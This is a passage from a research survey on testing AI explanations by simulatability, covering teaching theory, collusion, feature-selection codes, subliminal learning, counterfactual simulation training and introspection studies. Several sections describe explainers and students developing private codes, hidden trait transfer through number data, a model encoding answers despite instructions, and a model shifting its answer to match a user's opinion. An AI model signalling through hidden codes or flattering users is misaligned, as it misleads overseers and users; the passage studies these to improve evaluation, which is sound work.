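Their advice to include many of the task model's errors is sound but incomplete, since a simulator can match errors without any information about the model. Counting corrected and spoiled predictions separately would be a more direct check here too. Repeating the count for prompts without explanations would show how many changes come from the examples alone.

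They also advise using several language models, reporting each one's results, and giving preference to the better ones. Preferring better models has a drawback, however, because a model that follows explanations more reliably is also likely to have more knowledge of the task.

Novel or ambiguous tasks, such as the questions in ALMANACS, address that problem more directly because the simulator has less prior knowledge to use. The 2026 experiments used familiar tasks and simulators with at most 15 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. Larger models that reason might gain more from the explanations, or they might gain even less because they already know more of what the explanations contain.

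## Explanations that help only one learner

Naming a classifier's categories in plain English helps anyone who reads English. Other explanations help only a reader who already has something most readers lack. In the loan example, the messages "same" and "opposite" were useless without the code book. A test with a single simulator can't distinguish the two kinds of explanation, because the gain may be just as large for both. The difference matters to anyone who wants to give the explanation to another reader. Computer scientists who study teaching by example encountered this problem in the early 1990s and worked out how many fewer examples a teacher needs when relying on a particular learner.

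### Teaching every learner

*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) studies how a teacher can get a learner to identify a rule exactly. The rule, called a concept, labels every possible case as positive or negative, and the learner knows which class of concepts the rule belongs to. The teacher chooses some cases and shows the learner their correct labels. A learner is consistent if it never settles on a concept that contradicts these examples.

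Goldman and Kearns wanted the examples to work for every consistent learner, so together they must rule out every concept but one. The teaching dimension of a class $C$ is the number of examples this takes for the concept that is hardest to teach:

$$\mathrm{TD}(C) = \max_{c \in C}\ \min_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}(c)} |\tau|$$

Here $\mathcal{T}(c)$ contains every sequence of labelled examples that fits $c$ and no other concept in $C$, and $|\tau|$ is the length of the sequence $\tau$.

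Suppose a model approves a loan when the applicant's income reaches a threshold. Incomes run from £1,000 to £60,000 in whole thousands, and the threshold could be any of them. If the threshold is £30,000, the teacher can show a rejection at £29,000 and an approval at £30,000, and no other threshold fits both. The teaching dimension is two because neither example is enough alone: the approval also fits every lower threshold, and the rejection fits every higher one.

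A learner who always picks the highest threshold that fits the examples needs to see only the approval at £30,000. Goldman and Kearns compare their measure with an earlier one that assumes this kind of learner, who chooses the most specific concept consistent with the examples. The table shows how well learners with different ways of picking a threshold would predict the model on all 60 incomes from that one example.

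| Threshold the learner picks | After the approval only | After both examples |
|---|---|---|
| Highest that fits (£30,000) | 100% | 100% |
| Near the middle (£15,000) | 75% | 100% |
| Lowest that fits (£1,000) | 52% | 100% |

All three learners are consistent, but an experimenter who tested only the first would give the single example a perfect score. The first learner's habit is reasonable, since a helpful teacher might well choose the lowest income the model approves, but the learner still has to supply that assumption.

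Teaching a learner without such assumptions can take many more examples. In one of Goldman and Kearns's examples, one concept accepts every case, and each of the others rejects exactly one. With 100 cases, a teacher of the first concept has to show all 100, because any case left out might be the exception. A learner who assumes there is no exception until it sees one could learn the concept from a single case. Requiring an explanation to work for every conceivable reader would therefore rule out many good ones, so some shared assumptions have to be acceptable.

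### Collusion

Goldman and Kearns required the teacher's cases to work for every consistent learner. This was to exclude "agreed-upon coding schemes", which researchers call collusion, where the choice of cases identifies the concept and the labels don't matter. In the loan example, the teacher and learner might agree that the teacher will show the case £7,000 above the threshold, counting on from £1,000 after reaching £60,000. The teacher would then convey a threshold of £30,000 with an approval at £37,000, and a threshold of £58,000 with a rejection at £5,000. Both labels are correct, but only a learner who knows the code can find the threshold from the single case.

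Goldman and Mathias (1993), in *Teaching a Smarter Learner*, wanted a model of teaching without the odd results that come from having to teach any consistent learner. The condition they proposed against collusion is that more correct examples must not change the learner's mind. Fallat, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *On Batch Teaching Without Collusion*, state it formally. With slightly different letters, let $T(c)$ be the examples the teacher uses for concept $c$, and $L(S)$ the concept the learner picks after seeing a set of examples $S$. The condition is

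$$L(S) = c \quad \text{for every } S \supseteq T(c) \text{ that is consistent with } c$$

The habit of picking the highest threshold satisfies this condition. Once the learner has seen an approval at £30,000, that remains the highest threshold that fits, no matter how many rejections below it and approvals above it the learner sees.

The £7,000 code doesn't satisfy it. Suppose the learner sees approvals at both £37,000 and £38,000. If the threshold is £30,000, the £37,000 approval is the message and the £38,000 approval is extra. If the threshold is £31,000, the roles are reversed. The condition would therefore require the learner to pick both thresholds at once. Fallat and colleagues show that the condition requires only that such clashes be avoided, meaning that no two concepts may both be consistent with the combined examples for the pair.

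*On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (2026) still describes this condition as the most commonly accepted, but Fallat and colleagues argue that it can be too weak. Adapting their example to the seasons, suppose a model answers "yes" in two neighbouring seasons and "no" in the others. A teacher who always names the first of the two seasons satisfies the condition, and so does a teacher who always names the second.

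A learner who hears "yes in autumn" will take it to mean autumn and winter if it comes from the first teacher, but summer and autumn if it comes from the second. A learner who has the wrong teacher in mind will predict two of the four seasons correctly, which is no better than guessing. An explanation that named both seasons would work for everyone.

Fallat and colleagues therefore propose a stricter condition, which for a finite class means that no other teacher could assign the same set of messages differently. The seasons fail this condition, but the approvals in the loan example meet it. Only an approval at £60,000 fits a threshold of £60,000, so that message must belong to that threshold. Among the remaining messages, only an approval at £59,000 fits the next threshold down, and so on. A learner who knew which messages were possible could work out the teacher's convention without any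 prior agreement.

This theory requires the learner to identify the concept exactly, whereas a simulation test measures accuracy on a sample of cases. Real simulators also sometimes contradict the examples they have seen. But the theory still suggests two checks. Experimenters can add true and relevant material to an explanation to see whether the simulator's predictions stay accurate, and they can give the explanation to a simulator that had no part in producing it.

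### Encoding in the choice of features

Many explanations are a selection of features, such as a few words from a film review. The selection can work as a code. Suppose every review contains the words "the" and "and", and an explainer shows "the" when the model's verdict was positive and "and" when it was negative. Neither word has any bearing on the verdict, so only a reader who knows the code can infer the verdict from the word shown. This differs from plain label leakage, which reveals the verdict to any reader.

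*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) showed that such codes can arise when one network selects features and another learns to predict from the selection. Training rewards the pair for accurate predictions, so they can develop a code that nobody intended. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso et al., 2022) mentions a similar case, in which explainers trained for simulatability in an earlier project sometimes leaked the label by selecting only punctuation or very common words.

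Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, give a definition. Let $v$ be the selected features, $x_v$ their values and $y$ the output. An explanation encodes if, for some selection,

$$P(y \mid x_v,\ \text{the explainer selected } v) \neq P(y \mid x_v)$$

If half of all verdicts are positive, a review that contains "the" has a one-half probability of a positive verdict. That probability rises to one when we also know that the explainer selected "the", and the difference comes entirely from the explainer's choice.

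Whether an evaluation catches this code depends mainly on whether its simulator has a chance to learn it:

| Evaluation | Score for the "the" and "and" code |
|---|---|
| Simulator that sees explanations in training and testing | Perfect, once it has learned the code |
| Student that sees explanations only in training | No direct credit for the code |
| Leakage-adjusted simulatability, with a trained simulator | Undefined, because every explanation leaks |
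| Predictor trained on random selections of words | 50%, the same as guessing |
| Person who doesn't know the code | About 50% |

Jethani and colleagues proposed the test with random selections, which they call EVAL-X. Its predictor learns how each word relates to the output, but it isn't trained on the explainer's choices, so it can't learn what those choices signal.

A code is harder to detect when the selected words are somewhat informative themselves. Suppose some reviews contain both "slow" and "charming", and the explainer shows "slow" when the verdict was negative and "charming" when it was positive. If 60 per cent of the reviews containing "slow" get a negative verdict, a predictor trained on random selections will favour "negative" when given that word. The word's ordinary meaning then partly raises the explanation's score, even though the choice of word reveals much more about the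 verdict. A person shown "slow" would probably conclude that the slow pace decided the verdict, but the model may have relied on something the explainer never showed.

Puli and colleagues prove that EVAL-X can rank an encoding explanation above one that doesn't encode, and they propose a score that adds a penalty for what the selection itself reveals. When they asked a language model to select words that explained a text's sentiment, its selections encoded the answer even though they had instructed it not to do this.

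### Subliminal learning

The effect of training data can depend on the learner even when the data contains no code that a reader could learn. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only numbers in the required format and trained a second copy of the original model on about 10,000 of the results. Training raised the rate at which this student named the owl as its favourite animal from about 12 per cent to more than 60 per cent. Numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

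The preference generally didn't pass between different base models, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B. It did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which apparently started from the same weights. A model also didn't pick up the preference when it was given the numbers in a prompt instead of being trained on them.

Cloud and colleagues prove a result about a single small training step that helps to explain this. In simplified form, let the teacher and student start from the same weights, and let the teacher's weights then change by a small amount $\varepsilon d$. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J d$. If the student takes a step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by about $\eta\varepsilon J^\top J d$. The component of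 this change in the teacher's direction is proportional to

$$d \cdot \big(\eta\,\varepsilon\, J^\top J d\big) = \eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert J d \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

To this approximation, imitating the teacher on any inputs, even lists of numbers, never moves the student away from the change that made the teacher favor owls. If the student had different starting weights, its matrix would not match the teacher's, and imitation could move it toward or away from that change.

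Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with open models in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, but found that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed it.

These experiments concern training data and don't test explanations, but they give a reason for caution about student models that share a base model with the task model, as the BERT-base students in Pruthi's experiments did. The baseline student shares that base model too, so subtracting the baseline removes whatever the student picks up from the outputs alone. It wouldn't remove a similar effect of the explanations, if there is one. Testing a student from another model family would help rule this out. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, for example, the student that gained from Llama's chains of thought was a Qwen model, so a shared starting point is an unlikely cause of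 that gain.

### Training an explainer together with its student

Fernandes and colleagues extended Pruthi's protocol by training the explainer to help a student predict the task model. Their explainer produces a highlight by combining the attention of all the task model's attention heads, which each weigh the parts of the input differently. Training changes only how much each head counts in the highlight and leaves the task model unchanged.

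With $T$ for the task model and $S_\theta$ for the student, the explainer's settings $\phi$ solve a problem with another one inside it:

$$\theta^*(\phi) = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{sim}}(S_\theta(x), T(x)) + \beta L_{\text{expl}}\big], \qquad \phi^* = \arg\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{sim}}(S_{\theta^*(\phi)}(x), T(x))\big]$$

The student learns to match the task model's outputs and, through $L_{\text{expl}}$, its highlights. Training then adjusts the explainer to improve the student's predictions on other inputs, which the student sees without highlights. For simplicity, the formula omits the settings of the student's own explainer. Solving the inner problem from scratch each time would be too slow, so training alternates between small updates to the student and to the explainer.

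On film reviews, the trained explainer did much better than the standard ones, as measured by the median accuracy of five students in predicting the task model's outputs.

| Highlights | 500 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0% | 81.8% | 84.2% |
| Attention, all heads equally | 83.0% | 85.7% | 90.1% |
| Attention, last layer only | 80.9% | 83.2% | 91.5% |
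| Attention, trained explainer | 91.5% | 92.6% | 92.8% |

The trained explainer's advantage was smaller elsewhere. For image classification with the largest training set, its students reached 86.0 per cent, compared with 85.9 for equally weighted attention. For judging translation quality with the most data, a simple gradient method did slightly better than the trained explainer.

The students in these results trained alongside the explainer, and Fernandes and colleagues never reset them, so each explainer and its student could have adapted to each other. The procedure worked with five students trained from different random starting points, but each student had its own explainer. A better test of transfer, which the paper doesn't report, would freeze the explainer and use it to train a new student, preferably of a different kind.

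The paper also uses the same symbol for the data that guide the explainer and the data used to score the student, so they may be the same items. If they are, the scores would be too high even for the original student.

The form of the explanation also matters. In both Pruthi's and Fernandes's experiments, training through the student's attention may have favoured highlights based on attention. Integrated gradients did well in Pruthi's experiments but lowered accuracy in Fernandes's with 1,000 or 2,000 reviews. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that this may be because they used the full range of scores, while Pruthi and colleagues marked only the highest-scoring words.

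People took part only to judge plausibility. Three volunteers ranked four kinds of highlight for the image classifier by how well they matched the way the volunteers would explain a similar decision, and the trained explainer's highlights came first. Its highlights on film reviews also matched human annotations better than those of the standard methods. These results make it less likely that the explainer and student shared a private code, as does the student having to predict without highlights. But no one tested whether the highlights helped people predict the task model's outputs, and plausible highlights don't necessarily do that.

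### Training explanations against a fixed simulator

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* describes a method that trains only the task model. The simulator is a prompted language model with fixed weights, so the two can't develop a shared code together. The task model can still adapt to this particular simulator's knowledge and interpretation of text.

In the main experiments, Hase and Potts added a cue to a multiple-choice question, like the Stanford professor's opinion in the older hint tests. The task model reasoned and answered, and the simulator read the reasoning and predicted the task model's answer to the same question without the cue. When the prediction was wrong, the untrained task model rewrote the reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator got it right. Training then made the task model more likely to produce the successful versions and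 less likely to produce the failed ones.

After training, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote that a cue had influenced its answer. In one case, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and said she thought the answer was no. The model reasoned that eating it was wrong, but then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." Most people could predict from this what the model would have answered without the user's opinion, so the explanation's usefulness probably doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one simulator.

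Hase and Potts measured success by the geometric mean of two rates: how often the simulator was right when a cue had changed the answer, and how often it was right when a cue had not. A simulator that never predicts that a cue changed the answer scores zero. The gains carried over well to new datasets. This table shows results for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which was trained only on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions.

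| Questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.0% | 79.1% |
| Science questions | 54.7% | 89.8% |
| Everyday moral judgements | 35.8% | 63.6% |
| Medical exam questions | 24.7% | 71.8% |

For gpt-oss-120b, the gains also extended to cues not used in training, where the score reached 81 per cent. Reinforcement learning without the rewriting step levelled off at about 67 per cent.

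The method worked poorly for cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. With Qwen3-235B, another open model, training on such cues raised the score only from 53 to 57 per cent, while training on cues in favour of an answer raised it from 34 to 72 per cent. The benefits also did not transfer between cues and broader changes to a question.

Results were also weaker when Hase and Potts trained on those broader changes directly. On two of the five datasets, the reasoning became slightly more useful to the simulator, raising its accuracy by 2.4 and 3 points instead of 1.5. On two others, the simulator's accuracy rose because the task model's answers became easier to predict, even without the reasoning. Accuracy didn't rise on MMLU.

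One difficulty is that the task model has no information about which change the simulator will face. Hase and Potts showed this by moving the cue from the original question to the changed one. The task model had to pick a cue to discuss in advance. Its reasoning didn't help when it picked the wrong one, and using a different simulator would not fix that.

Hase and Potts also used the simulator to select those broader changes, keeping only cases where it disagreed with the task model about the correct answer, so that it would need the reasoning. This limits the effect of the task prior but tailors the training data to one simulator's prior. A simulator with different knowledge would disagree with the task model on other cases and might need explanations of different points.

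Hase and Potts trained with different simulators. Rewriting worked with Qwen3-235B and with DeepSeek-V3, whether or not DeepSeek-V3 reasoned before predicting, so the method doesn't depend on one simulator. Reinforcement learning alone gave very weak results with most of them. The resulting explanations might still depend on the simulator used in training, because these comparisons changed the simulator between training runs and didn't test explanations trained against one simulator on another, or on people.

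That further test is worth running even when the explanations are in plain English. The explanations that task models learned from CHIVE's reports were also readable, yet they helped weak simulators and made strong ones worse. Admissions about cues have a better chance of transferring, because they directly state what the answer would have been. Subtler changes in reasoning are less certain to transfer. In one example, the task model had to judge whether a man with a backpack, looking at objects on the ground, must be hiking. Before training, it reasoned that he might be on a street, and afterwards that he might just be standing. The new wording led the simulator to predict correctly that the model would still answer "no" if the man stood on a mountain trail, but another reader might have predicted that from either version.

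## Whether a gain shows that knowledge of the model was extracted

Researchers who report a simulatability gain usually want to conclude that the explanation passed on knowledge of how the task model decides. Getting from the score to that conclusion takes four premises:

1. The simulator predicts better with the explanation than in a matched baseline.
2. The improvement comes from the explanation's content.
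3. The content concerns how this particular task model decides.
4. Other learners could use the content too.

Suppose again that a model approves loans for applicants who earn at least £30,000. A note that gives this threshold would satisfy all four premises, but other notes could also produce a gain. "Consider each applicant carefully" might improve a hasty simulator's predictions, but it contains no information about the model. "Lenders tend to reject people with low incomes" is relevant, but it describes lenders in general. A coded message about each decision would help only a reader who has the code book.

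Earlier results threaten each premise, and for each threat there is a control.

| Premise | Finding that threatens it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Better than a matched baseline | Much of the language models' gain in Hong and Roth's study came from declining fewer questions | The same cases, the same other information and a forced answer in both conditions |
| The content causes the improvement | Random highlights raised the accuracy of Pruthi and colleagues' BiLSTM by 4.7 points | Irrelevant explanations of the same form and length |
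| The content concerns this task model | A bare list of class names beat every real method in Poché and colleagues' hidden-name test | Explanations from another model, or ones that only name the classes |
| Other learners could use it | Explanations learned from CHIVE's reports helped weak simulators and hurt strong ones | New simulators, including people, that had no part in producing the explanations |

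### The objection from world knowledge

In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) object that it is hard to ensure that people in a simulation test predict from the explanation and not from their knowledge of the world. The objection applies equally to language models used as simulators.

Subtracting the baseline only partly answers the objection, because an explanation can prompt a simulator to use knowledge it already had, as the example of the pea and the dollar bill showed. For example, a reader who learns that a model relied on cholesterol may use medical knowledge to infer the direction of the effect.

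Mayne and colleagues limit this problem by keeping the changed input close to the original, so the simulator needs few beliefs beyond those the explanation supplies. ALMANACS limits it by asking questions without objective answers. A third option is to train a task model to contradict common knowledge, for example by treating high cholesterol as a good sign. A simulator could then predict the model reliably only if the explanation mentioned the reversal. But results for implanted quirks may not apply to natural behavior. *Would this change your answer?* raises the same concern about tests of interpretability tools.

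Madsen and colleagues prefer to check a model's explanation against its own later behavior, without a simulator. In their example, Llama2-70B rejects an applicant with a biology degree for a senior software job. When asked to edit the CV, in five words or fewer, so that it would accept the applicant, it replaces the biology degree with one in computer science. The experimenter then submits the edited CV in a new conversation, so that the model can't just follow the earlier request. The model accepts the applicant, so the explanation passes the check.

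Madsen and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that remove information. A model either listed the words it needed to classify a text or blacked them out itself, and the explanation passed if the model could no longer classify the text without those words. On film reviews, the most faithful kind of explanation was edits for Llama2, lists of words for Mistral and blacked-out text for Falcon 40B. They conclude that self-explanations can't be trusted in general. Those models are now old, but the method still works on newer ones.

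The check covers only explanations that can be turned into an altered input, which excludes most ordinary prose. A model could also pass without explaining much, for example by blacking out an entire review, although Madsen and colleagues didn't see this happen.

World knowledge is a problem here too, but this time it is the task model's. Any competent writer can turn a positive film review into a negative one, and almost any classifier will label the two differently. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass by imitating people well enough in both tasks, without being able to model itself, and they would count its explanations as faithful. But such a pass wouldn't show that the explanations contained anything specific to that model. Testing for that requires a comparison with another model.

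### Swapping in another model's explanation

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any plausible explanation would help the simulator, whichever model wrote it. They replaced each task model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer about the same record. The simulator still had to predict the original task model's answer to the second record. To keep the substitute explanations good, they used only the top three models from each family.

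The table shows the normalized gains. The last column is the gain from another model's explanation divided by the gain from the task model's own.

| Task models | Own explanation | Another model's | Advantage in points (95% interval) | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) | 88% |
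| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) | 92% |

The advantage is statistically significant in every family but small, at about 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points of accuracy.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Part of the advantage could come from a model having seen its own reasoning before it wrote the explanation. But the Gemma 3 models also had an advantage, and they don't reason before they answer, so Mayne and colleagues see evidence of introspection as well.

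One of their cases illustrates model-specific content. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. In the second record, the employee had more education and had been at the company longer, and the two models gave different answers. All five simulators predicted the task model's answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

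Most of the gain may instead come from general reasoning about the task. Any capable model asked why an employee might leave is likely to mention pay, seniority and time at the company, and a simulator may benefit from being reminded of these factors. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found something similar with chains of thought. GPT-5-mini kept most of its gain when it read reasoning from a model other than the one it was predicting.

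However, the share of the gain that remains when two models' explanations are swapped doesn't measure how much of the content is general. Suppose models A and B give the same first answer, and the same simulator predicts both, with their own explanations and with each other's. If A and B also give the same second answer, swapping can't change the average score across the two, because a prediction that is right for one is right for the other. The whole advantage of a model's own explanation over the other model's must therefore come from cases where their second answers differ.

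Let $d$ be the share of cases where they differ, and $q$ the simulator's accuracy on those cases with the models' own explanations. In a yes-or-no task, a prediction that is right for A is then wrong for B, so accuracy with swapped explanations is $1-q$. The advantage in overall accuracy is

$$d\,\big[q-(1-q)\big] = d\,(2q-1)$$

The average advantage across the five families is about 0.8 points of accuracy. That would make $q$ 54 per cent if two models differed on 10 per cent of the second records and 52 per cent if they differed on 20 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These values of $d$ are illustrative, and the published averages don't come from a perfectly symmetrical swap, but the results suggest that the explanations did little to help simulators tell the models apart.

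On the remaining cases, the swap can't distinguish a general remark from a correct account of both models. Two doctors who trained at the same hospital may give the same reason for the same diagnosis, and the reason can be true of each. So the explanations may describe the task model accurately even if 90 per cent of the gain remains after the swap. Reporting accuracy separately for the cases where the two models differ would be a much sharper test.

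The advantage also varied with the task and the models. It was 4.6 points on breast cancer and 0.9 on moral dilemmas. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 exchanged explanations, it ranged from 3.4 to 8.9 points, depending on how much reasoning the models did. It was largest for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, where Claude's explanations produced only 72 per cent of the gain.

The paper describes its choice of simulators inconsistently, which could matter for effects this small. According to the main text, the simulators came from neither the task model's family nor the explainer's, but the printed formula for swapped explanations excludes only the explainer's family. If the formula is accurate, the two conditions used different mixes of simulators, whose average accuracy with explanations ranged from 77 to 84 per cent. No Claude model served as a simulator, so the mixes should be almost equivalent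 for the Claude task models, which makes their 2.3-point advantage the most secure of the five.

The experiment is better evidence of model-specific content than of privileged knowledge. The other model explained its own answer rather than describing the task model, and it hadn't seen the task model's other decisions. An outsider who had studied a thousand of those decisions might have written an explanation as good as the task model's own.

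### Whether a model can know itself better than an outsider

A fairer test gives the outsider the same evidence. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on facts about its own behavior and a second model on the same kind and number of facts about the first. They compared how well each predicted the first model's behavior on new datasets. The first model serves as its own simulator, and the test uses no explanations.

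The questions were about short answers. For example, a model had to predict the second character of the word it would use to continue a sentence, or whether the next number it gave in a sequence would be even. It couldn't reason step by step before predicting. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers with 48.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8 per cent. GPT-4o also predicted its own answers better than Llama predicted them. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

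Binder and colleagues suggest that a model first works out internally what it would answer, then identifies the property it was asked about. To test whether a model's predictions would change with its behavior, they trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its predictions then matched its new behavior in 35.4 per cent of cases and its old behavior in 21.7 per cent, although it had received no facts about that new behavior.

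This mechanism would also explain why models did no better than guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character. A model can't work out a whole story before producing the first word of its prediction.

Llama's advantage over GPT-4o disappeared when the two models predicted whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked, "Are you sure?", a question closer to self-explanation. Llama's predictions were 74.5 per cent accurate and GPT-4o's were 76.5 per cent accurate.

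*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) gives a reason for caution about the positive results. If two models had different training data or different tendencies in how they learn, one might predict itself better because of those differences, without any introspection. Binder and colleagues tested pairs in both directions, which rules out greater general ability as the cause. But each model might still predict itself better because it is more similar to itself than to the other model.

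Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on similarity in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained models to answer three kinds of question about a target model: what text a feature in its activations responds to, how replacing an activation with one from another input changes its output, and how removing a hint from a multiple-choice question changes its answer. The correct answers came from experiments or existing feature labels.

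The table lists these results with the others. The feature scores are a language model's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how well each description matched an existing label. The remaining figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Question | Target | Trained on itself | Outsider trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property of a short answer | Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 (GPT-4o) |
| Property of a short answer | GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
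| Change after "Are you sure?" | Llama 3.1 70B | 74.5 | 76.5 (GPT-4o) |
| What a feature responds to | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Effect of replacing an activation | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Effect of removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) |

Models closely related to the target did as well as the target on the feature task. Llama-3-8B, the previous version, scored 77.0, and an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.1. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9. Its activations have a different size, so it needed an extra layer to convert the smaller model's activations. When Li and colleagues first trained that layer to match the two models' activations, the score rose to 74.1. They conclude that similarity between two models' activations predicts how well one can explain the other.

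Some of what looks like self-knowledge on this task is therefore the ability to read a format, which a closely related model or a good translator can also have. This can't directly explain the result on the hint task, because the outsider received ordinary text. A model with the target's weights, apart from changes made by training, could instead try both versions of the question internally, as Binder and colleagues suggest.

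Li and colleagues also scored the feature descriptions with a simulation test, in which a language model read a description and predicted how strongly the feature would respond to each word in a text. The correlation with the true responses was 0.45 for Llama's descriptions of its own features, 0.41 for Qwen's descriptions of those features and 0.43 for the existing labels. Other readers could therefore use the self-trained model's descriptions, but Qwen's were only slightly less useful to them.

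*Would this change your answer?* found no advantage for self-prediction when it applied Binder's test to the claims from CHIVE. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were each trained on 23,944 examples about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other. On about 1,400 to 1,500 new claims per target, the other model predicted the target as well as the target predicted itself. The standard error of an accuracy on that many claims is a little over one percentage point, so the test should have detected an advantage like the 25 points in Li's hint task but could have missed one as small as Mayne and colleagues found.

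The paper offers two possible reasons for the disagreement with Li and colleagues, who used nearly the same pair of models. Privileged access may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues also found none for hints and follow-up questions. Or a model may need to learn the target's general habits before it benefits from access to itself, which takes longer when the behaviors are as varied as CHIVE's.

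The length of the answers may also matter. Li's hint task concerned a single letter, whereas CHIVE's behaviors occur in full responses to users, which a model can't easily reproduce internally before answering "yes" or "no". This fits Binder's failures with reviews and stories. But length doesn't obviously explain the result for "Are you sure?", so it is at most a partial explanation.

The null result might also arise because training changes the model, so that it describes its behavior before training. The researchers trained a version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty that kept its ordinary behavior almost unchanged, but it predicted CHIVE's outcomes no better, so this cause is unlikely.

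The premise that an explanation's content concerns this task model doesn't depend on whether the model has privileged access to itself. An outsider can describe a model accurately, and a model can describe itself accurately without introspection. For example, training that leads a model to give great weight to an employee's time at the company may also lead it to mention that factor when asked for reasons. Privileged access matters more for deciding whom to ask for an explanation, because a model that has it could report facts about itself that no study of its outputs would reveal.

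### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

The best evidence that other learners can use an explanation comes from learners very unlike the model. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach four of the world's leading grandmasters chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself.

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and they test for knowledge by whether it can be transferred to another agent and help with a task. In practice, a concept is a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer of AlphaZero's network. The method looks for the vector that solves

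$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that the concept constraints hold}$$

Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, favours a vector with few non-zero entries. This keeps irrelevant information out of the concept. The constraints tie the vector to the concept, which may concern a single position or the plan behind a sequence of moves.

Two filters then made it much less likely that a concept would be useless or already familiar. The first kept concepts that another AI agent that didn't already know them could learn and use. The second kept concepts containing information present in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. The second filter controls for the task prior, which for a grandmaster includes most of what people know about chess.

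The grandmasters received no verbal explanation. They tried to solve positions that illustrated a concept, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried again to find moves that fitted the concept. In one position, most players would continue their attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back rank to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

All four players predicted AlphaZero's moves better after studying examples, which is the kind of gain a simulation test measures, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. Schut and colleagues chose players this strong because they could generalise from a few positions without new vocabulary, so the result doesn't show that ordinary club players would benefit.

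Four players are also too few to establish the result securely. If each had been as likely to get worse as to improve, all four would have improved by chance one time in sixteen. The players were compared with their own earlier results, so the improvement could have several causes. They may have benefited from practice or from easier positions. They may also have become more willing to consider strange-looking moves after seeing that AlphaZero plays them, much as the participants in Yang and colleagues' experiment became more doubtful of a classifier in general. A control group could study equally surprising AlphaZero moves that illustrate unrelated concepts, then try the same test positions.

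AlphaZero's strength makes the result harder to interpret as a simulation test. Its move is usually the best one, so a player who has simply become better at chess will also match it more often. ALMANACS avoided questions with objective answers for this reason. Schut and colleagues, however, want players to get better at chess by learning from AlphaZero, and a truth about chess serves that aim whether or not it describes how AlphaZero picks its moves. Evidence that the concepts also describe AlphaZero has to come from its network, where the method found them, and not from the players' improvement.

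### Usefulness to one audience and claims about the model

On one view, an explanation only has to be useful to a stated audience. Usable information is defined relative to a reader, and Goldman and Kearns's results show how many more examples a teacher may need when every conceivable learner has to succeed. The chess concepts would be just as valuable if only grandmasters could use them. On this view, the claim "these explanations raise this audience's accuracy by ten points on these cases" needs no further support once the baseline is sound.

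The opposing view is that a claim about the model has to hold across simulators, because how a model decides doesn't depend on who reads about it. Explanations that improve one simulator's predictions but worsen another's can't support a simple claim that they describe the model well.

The second view is right about claims of extracted knowledge, but demanding the same gain from every simulator would be too strict. Simulators gain less from an explanation if they already know its content, and nothing if they can't understand it. A better requirement is that simulators with the necessary background, including those that had no part in producing the explanation, make the same correct predictions from it.

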